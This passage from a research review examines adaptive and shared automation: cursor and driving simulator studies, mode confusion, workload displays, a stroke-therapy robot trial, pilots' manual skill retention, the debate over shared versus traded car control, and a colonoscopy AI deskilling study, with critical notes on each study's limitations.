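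Whether the uninjured participants chose too little help depends on the goal. A lower α slowed them during the experiment but gave them more practice at controlling the arm. The study did not test whether they became more skilled.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) compared user-set help with automatic help. Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles to a target, under five conditions. The researchers' own system, BRACE, raised α when its estimate of the target was more certain or when obstacles were close.

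| Condition | Success rate | Time | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.4 s | 0.43 |
| User sets α | 86.8% | 4.5 s | 0.82 |
| Automatic, Reddy and colleagues' method | 89.8% | 5.6 s | 0.75 |
| Automatic, intervenes only when its action seems better | 92.5% | 5.1 s | 0.63 |
| Automatic, BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s | 0.89 |

Users were faster when they set α themselves than with two of the automatic systems, but they reached the target slightly less often. BRACE did best on every measure. It typically raised α from 0.28 to 0.74 within a few seconds as the target became clearer. A user would struggle to make that change by hand while also steering the cursor.

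It might therefore be sensible for the system to adjust α within a movement and for the user to set the limits between tasks, as in Gopinath and colleagues' design. This would also respect the wishes of people who prefer no help, as a few did in the cursor study.

### When the system asks first

Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, compared a trial in which a computer suggested each change in automation with one in which it imposed the change. The 40 participants performed a simulated air traffic control task and also monitored a gauge. The computer used their performance on the gauge to judge when they needed a different amount of automation.

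Participants controlled traffic significantly better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation. Clamann had expected the extra work of approving suggestions to hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no evidence of this.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only the automated periods. If participants refused suggestions that came at bad moments, the automated periods would be those when automation was most useful. A fair test would also compare performance over the whole session, including the time participants spent considering suggestions they refused.

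### What a change costs

Any of these arrangements can adjust the automated help at the wrong time or by the wrong amount. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu tested two triggers for adjusting it, the operator's performance and heart rate. Each trigger either reallocated the work completely or partially changed the level of automation.

Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but combining a heart-rate trigger with partial changes led to about 114% more errors than the other three combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. The problem appeared only when the two were combined, so a designer who tested the trigger and the size of the change separately could miss it. One possible reason is that heart rate is an imprecise sign of trouble, and a partial change based on it may give too little relief to make up for the disruption.

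In a second experiment, Lagu looked for the point at which the level of automation settled, but found no strong evidence that it did so within 30 minutes. According to the equations for adjusting difficulty, a well-damped loop will settle if the operator's ability stays constant. Many simulator experiments are shorter than 30 minutes, so they may mostly measure how people cope with a system that is still adjusting to them.

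The direction of a change also matters. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, had 31 people steer a simulated car at a constant 70 kilometers per hour while occasionally changing a CD. An eye tracker registered distraction when someone looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. Under the "backup" rule, people normally steered, and the automation took over when they were distracted. Under the "forced manual" rule, the automation normally steered and gave control back to them when they were distracted.

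| Measure (median, except the first and last rows) | Manual throughout | Backup | Forced manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with automated steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane center | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average distance while steering manually | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane center | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
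| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced manual rule had the smallest average error because the automation steered most of the time. But its largest errors were nearly twice those under the backup rule, and big enough to put the center of the car outside its 5-meter lane. Some partly automated cars use a similar rule, handing control back to inattentive drivers to discourage them from relying on the system too much. The rule didn't have that effect in this experiment, since people seemed to look away slightly more than when they steered throughout.

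Part of the harm may have come from the way control was handed over. During automated driving, the physical steering wheel no longer matched the angle of the simulated car's wheels. When control returned to the driver, the car's steering jumped to match the position of the steering wheel. A steering wheel that turned with the automation would have prevented this jump, but control would still have returned to a driver who was looking at a CD player.

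The backup rule also had a drawback. People looked away more than under the other two rules, presumably because they trusted the automation to take over. They could also get help whenever they liked by looking away. This is convenient when the automation never fails, as in this experiment, but could teach drivers a dangerous habit if the automation sometimes fails.

### Mode confusion

Researchers use the term mode confusion when an operator acts as if the system were in a different mode from its actual one. A driver might let go of the wheel, wrongly believing that automated steering is on, or steer against a system they thought was off. Each automatic change gives the operator another chance to make this mistake.

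With blended control, an operator can know that help is on and still be confused about how much they are getting. Suppose the system mistakenly commands 0 degrees of steering in a bend that needs 5. At an α of 0.8, the driver has to steer 25 degrees to turn the wheels 5 degrees. If α suddenly drops to 0.2 while the driver is still steering 25 degrees, the wheels turn 20 degrees, and a steering command that was correct becomes dangerous. A gradual change would give the driver time to notice and adjust.

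In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, the remote-control study mentioned earlier, ten people worked without help, ten got help based on the geometry of the task, and ten got it when the system detected negative emotions such as stress or frustration. In both assisted groups, the robot took over one of the two pairs of arms whenever it helped.

A pop-up message announced the help, but some participants were concentrating so hard on the camera view that they missed it. This led to minor conflicts when the robot started to move. The handle also moved under the operator's hand, but this physical signal came only after the help had begun.

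Average mental workload in the easiest task was 4.3 out of 10 without help, 5.9 with geometry-based help and 6.2 with emotion-based help. The differences were smaller in the next, harder task, where the averages were 7.4, 7.9 and 8.0. Overall satisfaction was slightly lower with emotion-based help than with geometry-based help, which the researchers think is partly because it was unpredictable early on. They did not test these differences for significance, and with ten people per group, chance could explain them.

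The system also estimated emotions poorly, and its choice among seven states matched participants' own descriptions of how they had felt only 26% of the time. Much of the help may therefore have come at the wrong moment, which would make even a well-explained system seem unpredictable.

### Mistaking a change in help for a change in ability

An operator who doesn't notice a change in the system's help may think their own ability has changed. In the simple formula from the measurement studies, performance = 1 − D × (1 − α) × (1 − skill), an operator with a skill of 0.4 scores 0.70 when D is 1 and α is 0.5. If the operator's skill improves to 0.5 and the system responds by cutting α to 0.2, the score falls to 0.60, so the operator seems to be getting worse. If skill instead drops to 0.3 through lack of practice and α rises to 0.8, the score rises to 0.86.

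This matters especially for adaptable automation, because operators who overestimate their ability may turn the help off when they still need it. Others may lose confidence because the help has faded, turn it back up, and miss the practice that was making them better.

The experiments contain hints of such misjudgments. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, the group with emotion-based help felt the most mastery of the tasks, at 8.4 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for the unassisted group. But it completed the smallest fraction of the hardest task, 40% compared with 53%. In the driving study, people stayed closer to the lane center when steering manually under the backup rule than when they steered throughout. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the automation had centered the car before handing it back. A driver who noticed only the smaller error might think they had steered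 better.

Neither study asked people to judge their unassisted ability, so this risk is plausible but undemonstrated. Researchers could test it by changing α without telling participants, then asking them to predict how well they would do alone.

### Showing the operator the system's estimate

A display could reduce these misunderstandings by showing how much help the system is giving and why. In the cursor study, the screen showed which target BRACE had inferred and how much it was helping. Farhadi and colleagues credit this feedback for much of users' satisfaction with BRACE, but they did not test the system without the feedback.

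A system can also display workload and leave the decision to the operators. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback*, tested such a display, developed at the aerospace company Honeywell, in an Airbus A320 simulator. It showed whether each of two crew members had low, medium or high workload, along with a five-minute history. When one had high workload and the other low, a text alert appeared, and the crew decided whether to pass the radio task from one to the other.

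Six men each completed four 15-minute trials with a partner who, unknown to them, was working for the researchers. In each trial, the researchers measured how quickly the participant responded to four imbalances in workload. If the participant did nothing for a minute, the partner stepped in.

| Average per trial | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Time with unbalanced workload, participant starts without the radio task | 190 s | 125 s |
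| Time with unbalanced workload, participant starts with the radio task | 212 s | 161 s |
| Correct requests to share the task | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Incorrect requests | 0.9 | 1.3 (not significantly different) |

The display significantly reduced the time during which workload was unbalanced and increased the number of correct requests. Task performance did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that watching the display hurt it or that sharing the work more evenly improved it. With only six participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

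Every participant also did the trials without the display before the trials with it. Several hours of prior training should have limited further improvement on the tasks, but participants may still have become better at recognizing imbalances. Only one participant held a pilot's license, and the help came from a human partner, not automation.

The biggest limitation is that the display showed the workload the researchers intended to create by changing the pace of the tasks, not a measurement of anyone's actual workload. It was therefore far more reliable than an estimate from physiological signals is likely to be. A display that was often wrong could prompt an overloaded operator to take on more work, though the operator could at least ignore it. Dorneich and colleagues call for more research on how accurate the estimate must be for people to keep trusting it.

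Participants did not use the text alerts because the graphical display already gave them the same information. In the driving study, three people complained that the bar showing the state of the automation was annoying, useless or distracting. However, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose how much information to see was no better than a fixed setting, so a designer can provide a good display without giving a busy operator another choice.

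## Evidence outside the laboratory: clinics, cockpits and roads

The simulator experiments on adaptive automation were too short for anyone to lose a skill, so evidence about lasting skill has to come from patients, pilots, drivers and doctors who have used automation for weeks or years. Most of that automation was not adaptive. One therapy robot for stroke patients adjusted its help to what each patient could do, but the autopilots and the colonoscopy aid that researchers have studied did not adjust to their users' performance.

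### A therapy robot that adjusts its help

Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019), in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, randomly assigned 770 stroke patients at four UK centers to three groups. One group trained with a commercial version of MIT-MANUS, the arm-therapy robot, which adjusted its help to each patient's needs. A second group received enhanced therapy, in which therapists guided patients through repeated practice of everyday tasks that matched the patients' goals. Both groups had 45-minute sessions three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of usual care. The third group had usual care alone.

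Success meant a gain of 3 to 6 points, depending on the patient's starting score, on a 57-point test of grasping, gripping, pinching and larger arm movements.

| | Robot | Enhanced therapy | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at three months | 44% | 50% | 42% |
| Success at six months | 47% | 54% | 44% |
| Average cost per patient over six months | £5,387 | £4,451 | £3,785 |

None of the differences in success was significant, but the uncertainty is wide. If 42% of patients succeed with usual care, the three-month result is compatible with a success rate of about 34% to 59% with the robot.

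The robot did improve arm movement. On a 66-point movement scale, the robot group scored 2.8 points higher than the usual-care group at three months and kept most of that lead at six months. This difference is smaller than the 4 or 5 points clinicians usually regard as important, and the improvement did not carry over to everyday life. At three months, the robot group managed daily activities slightly less well than the enhanced-therapy group. Rodgers and colleagues point out that the robot exercises included no gripping or pinching, and that many daily tasks need both hands.

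Because the researchers assigned treatments at random, the trial is good evidence about the robot program as a whole, although it is weakened by the 20% dropout in the usual-care group, twice the rate in the other groups. But the trial cannot isolate the effect of adjusting the help, because everyone who used the robot got adjustable help. The other groups also differed from the robot group in other ways. The enhanced-therapy group practiced different tasks, and the usual-care group did not get about 23 hours of extra therapy. The adjustment rule may have worked well without teaching patients to pick up a cup, because the robot did not train the grip. To test the rule, researchers would need another group that did the same exercises on the same robot with help of constant strength.

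The VA Robotics Trial, an earlier trial of the same robot, used a closer comparison, intensive therapy that copied the form and intensity of the robot's movements. The two groups' results did not differ significantly. However, a good therapist also gives less help as a patient improves, so this trial probably compared two kinds of adjustable help.

Smaller trials have compared different ways of helping. The meta-analysis *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (2026) covers 13 controlled trials with a total of 369 people, most of them stroke patients. In four of the trials, the experimental group improved significantly more than the control group:

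- One favored assist-as-needed over constant help.
- One favored help that followed the patient's intention to move over help at random. This is close to a comparison with a yoked control group, and suggests that the timing of help matters.
- One favored active help throughout over a mixture of active help and no help, which is awkward for the view that withdrawing help aids recovery.
- One favored physical help over virtual help.

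A single trial is weak evidence for assist-as-needed, but the lack of significant results in the other trials is not strong evidence against it, because the trials were small. They averaged 28 people, and a trial with 14 in each group would detect a true benefit of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Unlike stroke patients, who are trying to regain a skill, airline pilots have to keep one they rarely use. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the route and works out what comes next.

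All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in flying by basic instruments and navigating by radio beacons. Eleven still flew by hand at least sometimes with a flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls. Only two ever practiced without it, and none practiced beacon navigation.

The table shows how often the pilots made a significant error without the relevant automation. The first three rows are percentages of assigned courses, speeds and altitudes, and the other rows are percentages of pilots.

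| Error | How often |
|---|---|
| Off course on arrival | 2% (0% with full automation) |
| More than 10 knots off the assigned speed on arrival | 15% (8% with full automation) |
| More than 300 feet off the assigned altitude on arrival | 10% (2% with full automation) |
| Did not set the correct final approach course | 25% |
| Misjudged the point for breaking off the landing | 44% |
| Flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing | 38% |
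| Followed a faulty altimeter away from the assigned altitude | 75% |
| Set off a stall warning after the airspeed readings failed | 94% |

Only one pilot completed the navigation tasks without an error. Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem when an instrument failed, but many did not check that instrument against the others. Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-eye skills last fairly well if pilots learned them thoroughly, while the cognitive skills of manual flight, such as keeping track of position and diagnosing faults, fade without practice.

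The study alone cannot establish this. Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, and the study had no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown without it. Some of the pilots tested may always have been poor at diagnosing a failed airspeed system. The error rates also can't be compared directly, because a 10-knot deviation and a missed heading are not equally hard to avoid. Even the hand-eye results were mixed. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, pilots strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases after breaking off the landing.

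A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer strengthens the conclusion. They trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. This experiment is better evidence of forgetting because it measured the same people before and after the break. However, its pilots had stopped flying altogether, while airline pilots continue to watch the automation fly.

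Watching the automation closely might preserve some of the pilot's cognitive skills. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), perhaps because they had got out of the habit of following the automation. But the researchers measured both in the same session, so a pilot who was inattentive that day would have scored badly on each without having lost any skill. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

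Later research has similar problems. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a 2016 simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which short-haul pilots had better manual control than long-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots make fewer landings each year, so lack of practice is a plausible cause, but the two groups also flew different types of aircraft. De Winter and colleagues call the evidence for deskilling correlational, and note that a pilot who flies badly by hand may have forgotten the skill or may never have had enough practice.

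Writing about medical education in *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) use "never-skilling" to mean failing to acquire a skill that should have formed, rather than losing one. The distinction matters for younger pilots. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly reassuring result for hand-eye skills may not apply if airlines cut back on basic manual training.

Skills that have faded may come back quickly. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues in which people learned to keep a model plane level and pointed straight ahead despite disturbances. After a break of one or two years, they did worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. This is encouraging for refresher training, but a pilot who has to take over on a landing approach doesn't have 15 minutes to regain the skill.

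### Manual flying as a matter of policy

Airlines can maintain pilots' manual flying skills without measuring them by having pilots turn the automation off from time to time. In 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert that asked airlines to "permit and encourage manual flight operations" when conditions allow. According to the excerpt that de Winter and colleagues quote, manual flying should at least periodically include the whole departure and arrival, and potentially the entire flight.

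This is close to Bainbridge's proposal of regular hands-on control. Unlike an adaptive rule, it does not require an estimate of the pilot's skill. It also lets crews choose a quiet moment, whereas a rule that handed over control whenever skill seemed low might do so in bad weather. But a pilot who is getting rusty gets no more practice than any other pilot, and practice "when conditions permit" tends to happen in easy conditions.

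How much the policy helps probably depends on which systems the pilots turn off. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but keeps the flight director and the map display is mostly practicing hand-eye skills, which last best without practice. Casner and colleagues think flying by hand with a flight director is probably not enough even to keep instrument scanning sharp. They recommend some practice without the flight director, and more frequent practice of navigation and fault diagnosis, which pilots could do on a computer-based simulator.

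The content of the practice matters too. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but these seven handled the instrument failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit from the training.

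Neither the FAA's alert nor these studies show how much manual flying is enough. To find out, an airline could randomly assign pilots to different amounts and kinds of manual practice, then test all of them without automation a year later.

### Sharing or trading control of a car

Drivers have no recurrent training, so the design of the car has to compensate. De Winter and colleagues describe a debate they had held in front of students for about ten years, on whether a driver and an imperfect automated system should share control or trade it. In the debate, shared control means haptic steering. Whether help should adapt is a separate question, since either arrangement can be fixed or adaptive.

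Abbink argues for sharing control rather than trading it as long as the driver remains responsible for taking over. In Abbink's view, trading works in aviation because airlines select and train pilots, who work in pairs and usually have more time to deal with a problem than drivers, who may have only seconds. A driver who can feel the system's forces learns its limits and is already steering when it fails. In a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while those who had been trading it did not. *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021), another simulator study, also found that haptic sharing made takeovers safer.

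De Winter replies that such failures are rare, and that keeping the driver involved also keeps the driver's mistakes. The argument draws on a simulator experiment about swerving to avoid a pedestrian. Suppose the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into danger in the other 1%. De Winter estimates the following number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers | Collisions |
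|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong haptic guidance | 55 |
| Driver with weak haptic guidance | 228 |

A driver with haptic guidance can crash even when the guidance is right, whereas automation alone crashes only when it is wrong. De Winter calculates that automation alone would cause fewer crashes than a driver with haptic guidance even if it were wrong a quarter of the time. This is a good argument for letting a car take over in the last second before a collision. It applies less to ordinary driving, when the driver has time to stop paying attention. Abbink treats emergency systems separately for this reason, and because they act faster than any driver could.

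De Winter also points out that the benefits of haptic guidance in routine driving are modest. On a wide simulated road, for example, guidance reduced the average distance from the lane center from 23 centimeters to about 15. Drivers may also offset some of the added safety by driving faster. In an experiment by Melman and colleagues, drivers averaged 113 kilometers per hour with guidance and 106 without it. The researchers prevented this increase by gradually weakening the guidance above a certain speed. This simple adaptive rule responds to what the driver is doing without having to estimate skill or workload.

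Neither side has direct evidence on deskilling. Abbink expects that drivers who keep steering will keep their skill. De Winter cites the guidance hypothesis and suggests that the long-term effects of haptic sharing might be worse than those of trading control, because the feel of the wheel differs between assisted and manual driving. But the guidance hypothesis is about how people learn, and most drivers learned to steer long before they bought a car with lane-keeping. Abbink's expectation seems more plausible for steering, since a driver who shares control still gets some practice. It is less clear that sharing control preserves the habit of looking for hazards.

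Petermeijer, who takes the middle position, makes a related point: there is little evidence that a driver whose hands are on the wheel also has their mind on the road. Petermeijer proposes that the choice should depend on how complex the surroundings are:

- **Simple surroundings,** such as a quiet highway: trade control, because the system can warn the driver well in advance.
- **Moderately complex surroundings:** share control, because the system may make mistakes that the driver has to correct immediately.
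- **Very complex surroundings,** such as a crowded city center: let the driver steer alone.

This is a reasonable compromise, but the performance curves behind it are hypothetical. The boundaries will also move as automation improves. A car that followed the scheme would have to change modes when it went from the highway into a city, which brings back the problem of mode confusion.

### What long-term drivers report

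Millions of drivers could in principle provide evidence on how steering assistance affects them over several years, but data on their unassisted skill are scarce. In interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, some users of Tesla's Autopilot said they felt uncomfortable or somewhat scared when they had to use a manually driven car after getting used to automated driving.

Those drivers may have lost skill or confidence, or may just have been in an unfamiliar car. They had chosen to buy and use the system, so they may differ from other drivers in ways unrelated to it. Interviews like these can show that some people notice a change, but not how common the change is, whether these people drive worse, or whether Autopilot is the cause.

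Crash reports don't answer the question either. Carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technology in the United States between July 2021 and May 2022, but a count of crashes doesn't show whether a driver using the automation had lost skill, was inattentive, was badly placed to take over or was unlucky. De Winter and colleagues call for data from real driving because the arguments on both sides rest mainly on simulator studies.

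### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

The most widely discussed measurement of how people perform without automation after it has been introduced comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor does all the steering and decides what to do about each mark, so the system is a detection aid rather than a form of shared control. It also did not adapt to the doctor. It was on for some dates and off for others as part of a randomized trial of screening.

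The researchers compared examinations from about three months before the system arrived with those from about three months afterwards. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations with the system in place, to give doctors time to get used to it. The main measure was the proportion of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
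|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in unassisted examinations was statistically significant (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained so when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The apparent effect of AI also depends on the baseline. In the last two columns, detection is about 3 points higher with AI than without it. Detection with AI was still about 3 points lower than before AI arrived, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, if exposure to it had already made the unassisted doctors worse.

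But another change at the clinics could also have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The doctors may also have been more tired or hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

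Detection fell at all four clinics, so a problem at a single clinic is unlikely to explain the drop. But it fell most at the two clinics with the highest rates beforehand, which is what would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a difference that could easily be chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the overall drop. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

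If AI was responsible, a change in attention seems a more likely explanation than lack of practice. The doctors did at least 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, so it would be surprising if they had lost a skill in three months while still using it nearly half the time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A change in attention might reverse within days if the clinics removed the system, whereas deskilling in the strict sense would not.

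Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons not to conclude that AI alone was causing deskilling. A later study by Okumura and colleagues suggests that long-term use of a similar detection aid does not cause deskilling. A commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". Doctors could plausibly learn from an aid that keeps pointing out polyps they would have missed, much as a trainee learns from a supervisor.

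A before-and-after comparison at clinics that all adopted AI cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that winter. Data from similar clinics that did not adopt it would have shown how much detection fell without AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would work for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. If each period lasted months and ended with unassisted examinations, the trial could also show whether any loss persists.
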